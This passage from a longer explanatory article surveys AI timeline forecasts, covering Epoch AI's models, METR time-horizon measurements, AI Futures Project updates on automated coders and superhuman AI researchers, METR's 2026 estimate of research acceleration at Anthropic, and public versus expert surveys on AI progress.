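- More labor leads to more research progress, if researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. Davidson raised his estimate only slightly. A doubling of progress counts against the view that extra labor barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still limit the speedup to several times today's pace.
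- More research leads to better AI. This was a little stronger than he had thought, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from AI simply being easier to improve.

Davidson made a "strong update" toward an earlier date for the full automation of AI research. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterward and called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and economic model

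In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which estimates the computing power required from the performance of language models instead of a comparison with the brain. Language models learn by predicting text, and their errors shrink fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power. Epoch AI asked how small the errors would have to become before a judge could no longer distinguish the model's work from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that good could presumably do the intellectual work behind such a paper.

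Suppose each word adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of a perfect judge's odds that a machine wrote the text. A judge who starts from even odds is 99% sure when this logarithm reaches ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 460 words. For the model to escape detection for 4,600 words, each word must add only 0.001. The error curve then shows how much computing power that would take. Human judges would need more text than a perfect judge, so Epoch AI also estimated how much more and lowered the computing requirement accordingly.

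The approach gave a median in the 2030s, earlier than Cotra's. By then researchers at Epoch AI also had a more realistic estimate of how fast algorithms were improving. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* cites data from the group's director, Jaime Sevilla, showing that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. That was much faster than Cotra had assumed, but slower than the threefold growth a year in Epoch AI's later figures.

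The Direct Approach avoids uncertain assumptions about the brain, but it introduces uncertainty about what an AI that can imitate human writing is able to do. An AI might transform the economy even if anyone could tell its writing from a human's, which would make the requirement too high. Or it might write a convincing paper without being able to do the experiments, which would make the requirement too low. Much of the recent improvement in AI has also come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before they answer. Neither necessarily makes a model better at predicting human text, so the error curve has become a less complete guide to ability.

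Epoch AI's later model, GATE (2025), connects effective compute to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, more effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of work tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more computing power. GATE can show growth rising gradually as AI takes over one task after another, whereas Cotra's model has a single threshold. The user still has to assume how much effective compute it would take to automate everything, which is also the most uncertain number in Cotra's model. Epoch AI offered GATE for exploring scenarios, not for predicting precise dates.

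### Semi-informative priors

Davidson had earlier built a model that, in its basic form, needs no estimate of the computing power required. Semi-informative priors treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and asks how likely the next ones are to succeed. It generalizes a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the first attempt had a 1 in *m* chance and *n* attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next *k* attempts is

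k / (n + m + k − 1)

Suppose each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as one attempt, and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success. By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, which gives a 4% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. Laplace's original rule raises this to 20%, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding within a year.

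Davidson varied the starting date, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and the definition of an attempt, including definitions based on the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Epoch AI summarizes the combined result as a 6% chance by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

In the basic version, the chance of success falls with each year of failure, however much AI improves. If the six years from 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the chance of success in the following year falls from 1 in 365 to 1 in 371. When attempts depend on computing power instead, the rapid growth since 2020 means more attempts per year and earlier dates. The model made sense as a starting point for someone who knew little about AI, but it leaves out a great deal of evidence that is now available, and Davidson's recent views are based on that evidence.

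### Epoch AI's comparison of the models

Epoch AI compared five models in a literature review that uses forecasts from about the end of 2022. Its staff weighted each model by how much they trusted its assumptions and method.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
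| Past jumps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Copying a human brain in software | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |
| Weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

The biological anchors and brain copying models, which follow the inputs to a particular technology, gave the two earliest medians. The other three rely on historical patterns and assign a lot of probability to a wait of centuries. Combining the two types produces a median of 2089, decades away from any individual model's median. Epoch AI warned that the result depended heavily on the weights and the method of averaging, and that the forecasts didn't all use the same definition of the milestone.

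Judgment-based forecasts were much earlier, with a combined median of 2045. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, gave 2043. Epoch AI could not tell whether these forecasters distrusted the models' methods or accepted the methods but would have used different inputs. The inputs to Cotra's model did turn out to need changing.

### Objections to the models

The most common criticism is that the computing requirement is a guess, and calculating with it makes the result look more scientific than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the computing power used by brains and evolution is a poor guide to what an AI would need. Research in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla exposed the same weakness. It showed how to get better results from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. This should bring AI closer, but it pushed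 Cotra's date later, because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain and the finding increased her estimate of the data required.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the choice of anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date as the full mixture. This shows that the medium anchor lies near the middle of Cotra's range, but the whole range could still be too high or too low. In response, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computing requirement is the hard part, and points out that Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced the biological estimates with his own. The AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's group, also uses effective compute, but ties it to measurements of what AI can do.

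Astral Codex Ten also argues that METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of each training example. Models that learned much of what they know by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short training examples can teach longer tasks than Cotra assumed in 2020.

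Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms but argues that the model is still useful for setting rough limits. Rough limits are adequate for Open Philanthropy's question, which was whether transformative AI within 20 years was plausible enough to prepare for, but they can't show whether 2035 is more likely than 2045.

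Another objection is that computing power may not be what holds AI back. Cotra's approach is based on treating compute as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made, and that her estimates of computing power were not the same as an overall forecast. Progress since then has mostly followed computing power and steady improvements in algorithms, as Cotra assumed, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late.

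Inputs other than computing power could still become the bottleneck. In 2022 a commenter on Cotra's update compared her estimate of 22 trillion training examples with the roughly 3.2 trillion words and word fragments of public text. Developers have since made progress with other kinds of data and training, but nobody knows whether these will be enough for work where success is hard to judge. As Davidson fears, computing power itself could also slow the feedback loop, because automated researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

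Critics can also accept the calculation but dispute that such AI would cause the growth specified in the definition. A model able to do any remote job would not double the economy in three years if people first had to build factories, approve medicines and reorganize companies. Cotra avoids this problem by assuming that people use the AI wherever it is profitable, and GATE includes some of the economic constraints. Actual growth of 20% or more should therefore come later than Cotra's date, to allow time for adoption, while AI that can automate research should come earlier.

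## Models that extrapolate measured AI performance

Forecasters can also choose a measure of AI performance, estimate how fast it is rising, and decide what level would amount to the milestone. They then have to guess what score would show that an AI can do the whole job, but not how much computing power a human-level AI needs. The AI Futures Project has published several forecasts of this kind. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest in the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors expected it in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

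### How METR measures time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at tasks that people finish quickly and fail at those that take people a long time. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour time horizon might spend only minutes on a 12-hour task.

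METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate and 70 minutes for 80%. Tasks had to be about a tenth as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The 50% figure is more relevant to work that someone can check and easily redo, and the 80% figure to work where a failure would have serious consequences.

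In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A steady doubling is easy to extrapolate, as Greenblatt did to test Anthropic's date, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, they are a third to half as long as on METR's. A model with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of six working weeks on the easily checked software tasks and about five hours on the company tasks.

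Testing long tasks also takes weeks of human work, because someone has to do them to establish how long they take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, introduced by AI Futures in December 2025, projects the growth of effective compute, including AI's own contribution to better algorithms. To forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, the group also estimated how much effective compute one would need. It compared past models' time horizons with their effective compute, chose the time horizon that an AC would have, and extrapolated the relationship to that time horizon.

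Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an AC. An AI that can complete year-long projects half the time might still be unable to replace a company's engineers, who also maintain old code, settle priorities with colleagues and notice when a project is going wrong. The group doubts that any finite time horizon would be enough to guarantee an AC.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each one takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

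d × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

months. The total can never exceed *d/r*, so a forecaster who assumes a 5-month first doubling and a 10% speedup each time has also assumed that time horizons become infinite within 50 months. The table applies these invented numbers to a model that starts at 12 hours.

| Time horizon required | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
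| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 37 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 70 months | 39 months |

The four answers span more than three and a half years, although they all start from the same measurement and the same first doubling.

### Coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate what an AC would require. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The simple version of their method assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. If U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at which an AC exists, and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

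d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That requires log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

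| Uplift today | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |

The level required for an AC has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays the date by only four months, whereas uncertainty about the endpoint could move the time-horizon forecast by years. The doubling time and today's uplift affect the date much more, and both are hard to measure.

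To estimate today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated a METR experiment's result of 1.04 to 1.2 as close to a lower limit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which is probably harder to speed up than coding alone.

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift above 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model that staff had just started using, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling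 was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they become more excited.

There are good reasons to distrust the surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wanted to know what the April survey had asked and how long people had spent answering.

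Anthropic's code output provides a check that doesn't rely on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied an uplift above 2 for researchers as a whole, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). AI often writes longer code than a person would, so the new code may not be as concise.

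### Revenue, and the agreement between methods

The group's other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and AI had been gaining about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much an AI company would earn when it first had an AC and finds the corresponding ECI score. If that revenue were ten times today's, an AC would arrive in a year at the recent growth rate, or in about 15 months if revenue grew sixfold a year.

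Companies report revenue, so it is easier to check than a staff survey. But it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since its revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold.

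Kokotajlo's inputs for time horizons, uplift and revenue all produced similar AC dates, which the group found somewhat reassuring. However, he chose all three sets of inputs himself, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Group members tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but accepted that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his inputs for it.

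### The forecasts from AI 2027 to August 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario for AI development in enough detail for readers to check it against events. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, and the scenario then splits into two endings, one where companies keep racing and one where they slow down. It attracted attention partly because of Kokotajlo's forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed.

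*AI 2027* uses 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. A scenario this detailed is also much less likely than the general development it describes. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to one element of the plot, the goals that the AIs adopt.

The group's dates moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January, 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and the end of 2029 by August. One reason was Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument that after AI mastered the standard tests, closing the gap between those tests and real engineering work would take more time. The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of this delay came from a lower estimate of how much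 AI would speed up AI research before it could replace the engineers. Less than a year later, METR's report cast doubt on that estimate.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change partly to Anthropic's revenue still growing tenfold a year and partly to events staying fairly close to the scenario. It also gave a little weight to AI company researchers' continued predictions that AI would soon automate their work.

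Kokotajlo's August median was six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation because the full model lets growth accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. He also considered the pace of events, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had by then estimated at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

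Lifland made his own forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. The group's 10% dates all fell in the first half of 2027, but the 90% dates ranged from 2030 for Kokotajlo to 2070 for Lifland. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

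### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures.

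METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

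Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to standard tests than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

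Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), even the people who saw the redacted evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. The report is still much better evidence than a staff survey, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and based its main estimate on test scores. It covers one company and one year, and provides little evidence about work where success is hard to define.

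Anthropic has come close to confirming the finding. It wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### The November 2026 forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, all six authors (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

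The group calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4 if it is three times as fast. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers lowers AI's contribution to 1.3.

A speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It was also far above what the group had expected in August, when even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The authors then tried several ways of forecasting the SAR.

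| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
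| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research judgment, which the group calls research taste, is skill at choosing which experiments to run. An SAR needs this skill because it must decide what to investigate as well as write the code. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so its 2027 date doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop. Davidson's model assumes such a loop, in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone.

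Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about themselves, so the dates are not independent. If the true speedup from AI is nearer 1.3, several of the dates would be later.

The February 2027 date is the least reliable. The group produced it by running its August model many times and discarding every simulation that did not match the new evidence. This is a sound way to update a forecast if the model is basically right, but fewer than 4 in 100 simulations matched. There is therefore a good chance that the model contains a mistake, and the remaining simulations may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The group looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The date also moved later when the group added the requirement that simulations show a speedup of 1.2 in May, because many of the simulations this excluded had been improving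 faster than Anthropic seems to have.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also took METR's report seriously but moved his forecast less. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but he would be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He noted that small differences in the rate of acceleration can lead to large differences in the date.

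### Does faster AI research lead to TED-AI?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later decided that people were concluding too much from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects most strongly to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research could soon match top experts in everything else.

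Feedback is unusually easy to get in AI research, because a researcher can run an experiment on a computer and measure the result. Law, management and medicine have fewer clear measures of performance, and the data may exist only in hospital and company records, or not at all. People who expect TED-AI to take a long time often expect this kind of data to be the bottleneck. Tadepalli argues that faster coding and experiments at Anthropic give people who already believed this no reason to change their minds.

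Mowshowitz gives the usual answer that a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI and so would soon have a TED-AI. Superhuman researchers might find ways for AI to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, or invent better training for work that is hard to score. Four days before Tadepalli's article, Davidson had argued that METR's report was also evidence, though weaker, about this later stage. Davidson reasoned that extra research effort still seems to produce better AI, and an SAR would supply a great deal of it.

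Davidson's argument supports continued progress after an SAR, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so Tadepalli's point about other kinds of work remains mostly unanswered. The November forecast depends heavily on how soon TED-AI follows an SAR. At one end of the group's straight-line calculation, an SAR arrives in September 2027, which would leave less than four months for TED-AI to follow before the end of the year. In August, Halstead gave a one-in-four chance that hidden obstacles would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months.

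Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out training compute as a cause, but not experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experimental compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli therefore expects experimental compute to have mattered about as much as AI.

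By that model, however, doubling the growth in experimental compute explains only about 30% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Compute would have to have grown much faster than that to explain half. If Anthropic did expand its experiments this way, AI's share is still lower than METR's 80%. The trend is also harder to extend, because a company can run out of computers to move into research.

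Tadepalli is also skeptical of the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October, in informal Slack polls answered with emoji. He calculates that even a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The 98% figure fits a rule in which making researchers *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many of them. With a sevenfold uplift, one researcher in 49, or about 2% of them, working with the AI would be worth as much as all of them working without it.

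When OpenAI asked its researchers this kind of question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. By the same rule, that is an uplift of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI's question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so the total uplift must be higher than 1.3. Anthropic may also have had better internal models. Cotra needed an uplift of about 10 to explain METR's result and accepted the implication, writing that Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers would reject that implication if asked. Asking them OpenAI's question would help settle this.

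Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence that AI's help with research was not yet decisive. The company's Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in late 2026, although its reported results on automating research resembled OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Public models may not show the companies' relative positions accurately, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have had much stronger unreleased models.

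### Comparison with powerful AI

TED-AI is the closest of the group's milestones to Anthropic's powerful AI. Both cover most or all intellectual work and compare AI with the best people in each field. An AC could do all the coding at an AI company and still be weak in biology. An SAR could automate AI research, the first of the three kinds of work in Greenblatt's version of powerful AI, without being able to automate other sciences or office work.

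TED-AI is broader in one respect, because it must match experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while powerful AI must beat Nobel Prize winners only in most fields. Powerful AI must also run as millions of fast copies, but this probably adds little delay unless each copy is very expensive, since a company with a TED-AI would have strong reasons to run as many copies as it could.

Even after the change in November, the AI Futures Project's dates were later than the "late 2026 or early 2027" on Anthropic's website. A 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 implies a considerably smaller chance by the end of April 2027. The forecast is much closer to what Amodei said in 2026, when he pointed to roughly 2027 or the first half of 2028.

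## Different groups asked the same question

AI Impacts showed how much wording matters by asking similar researchers differently worded questions. Other surveys ask different kinds of people the same question, about the same year. If their answers differ, the written definition can't be the reason. The groups may have read the words differently, known different things, or had different ideas about how AI will develop.

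### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees. The two groups answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

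| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they think AI could do by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could do four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
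| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The first row gives shares of people, not probabilities, and a modest difference in dates can produce a large difference in shares. If each group's best-guess dates for the discovery followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the staff's average date would be about eight years earlier than the public's. With a standard deviation of two years, it would be just over three years earlier.

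The two groups disagreed about how quickly AI would improve, but they largely agreed about what it could do in 2026, so they probably read the list of tasks in much the same way. People might still disagree about what counts as a Nobel-level discovery by AI. Two Google DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so some respondents may have thought that AI had already qualified.

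The samples also differed, according to a Korean summary of the study by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its staff internally and did not weight the answers. The adults could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The 39% figure excludes them. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would lower it to between 31% and 34%, slightly widening the gap with the staff.

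Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, and the implied growth rate from 5.4% to 5.6%.

Neither group forecast economic growth directly. The researchers calculated it by entering each person's answers into an economic model from Korinek, Jones and colleagues' (2026) *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises output and forces displaced workers to look for jobs in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues had already used it to produce three scenarios for 2030. In the one they call extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median Anthropic employee's answers imply even faster growth, not far below the 20% to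 30% that Cotra used to define transformative AI. The public's 5.4% would still be roughly twice the recent rate.

The survey had separate questions on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. Park reports that beliefs about time savings contributed the most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. So even if the two groups agreed about when AI would be able to do each task, they would probably still differ a good deal on growth.

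Beliefs about time savings depend partly on what people experience now. Anthropic's staff do a lot of programming, where AI is especially useful, and they can often use new models before anyone else. They may also overestimate their savings in 2026, since METR has found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. If so, that error explains some of the disagreement about 2030.

The groups did not seem to differ in how they think the labor market works. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found this link to be very similar in the two groups. So an employee who expects mass unemployment and a member of the public who doesn't may agree about how the economy works but expect different things from AI.

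### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Anthropic's staff are an unusual group of insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has assembled a broader group of experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions each month. It has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Superforecasters have outstanding records of predicting world events, but not necessarily any special knowledge of AI.

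The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public thought 12%. Superforecasters, who had no stake in the field, mostly agreed with the experts, which suggests that the experts were not just overestimating their field's importance. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters tended to expect less progress. Both groups could still have made the same mistake, and AI has since beaten several of the panel's benchmark forecasts.

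Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% when the panel began. By 2040, they expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the car. These effects are large, but the leaders of AI companies have described much larger and earlier ones. Comparing experts with these leaders is less exact than comparing experts with the public, because the leaders chose their own words.

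LEAP also described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI beats any human software engineer, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies in between. The rapid scenario is the panel's closest equivalent to Anthropic's powerful AI.

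Panelists predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of the world. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate one. Aigazine, a news site, mistook the first figure for the probability of the scenario and reported "23% odds on rapid AI progress". The institute originally made the same error in its own report.

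The institute used this method because nobody can objectively measure which scenario the world most resembles. But the share of votes a panelist expects a scenario to get can differ greatly from the probability they give it. One panelist might be certain that 2030 will look moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 38% chance of a rapid world, and expect 60% of the panel to vote "rapid" in that case and nobody to otherwise. Both would answer about 23%, though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance and the second gives it 38%. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger known as titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute revised both the report and its announcement.

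The corrected figure can't be compared with the 91% from Anthropic's staff, because it is a predicted vote on a scenario with several demanding conditions, while the 91% is the share of employees who expect AI to be able to make a single great discovery.

### Economists on AI's abilities and effects

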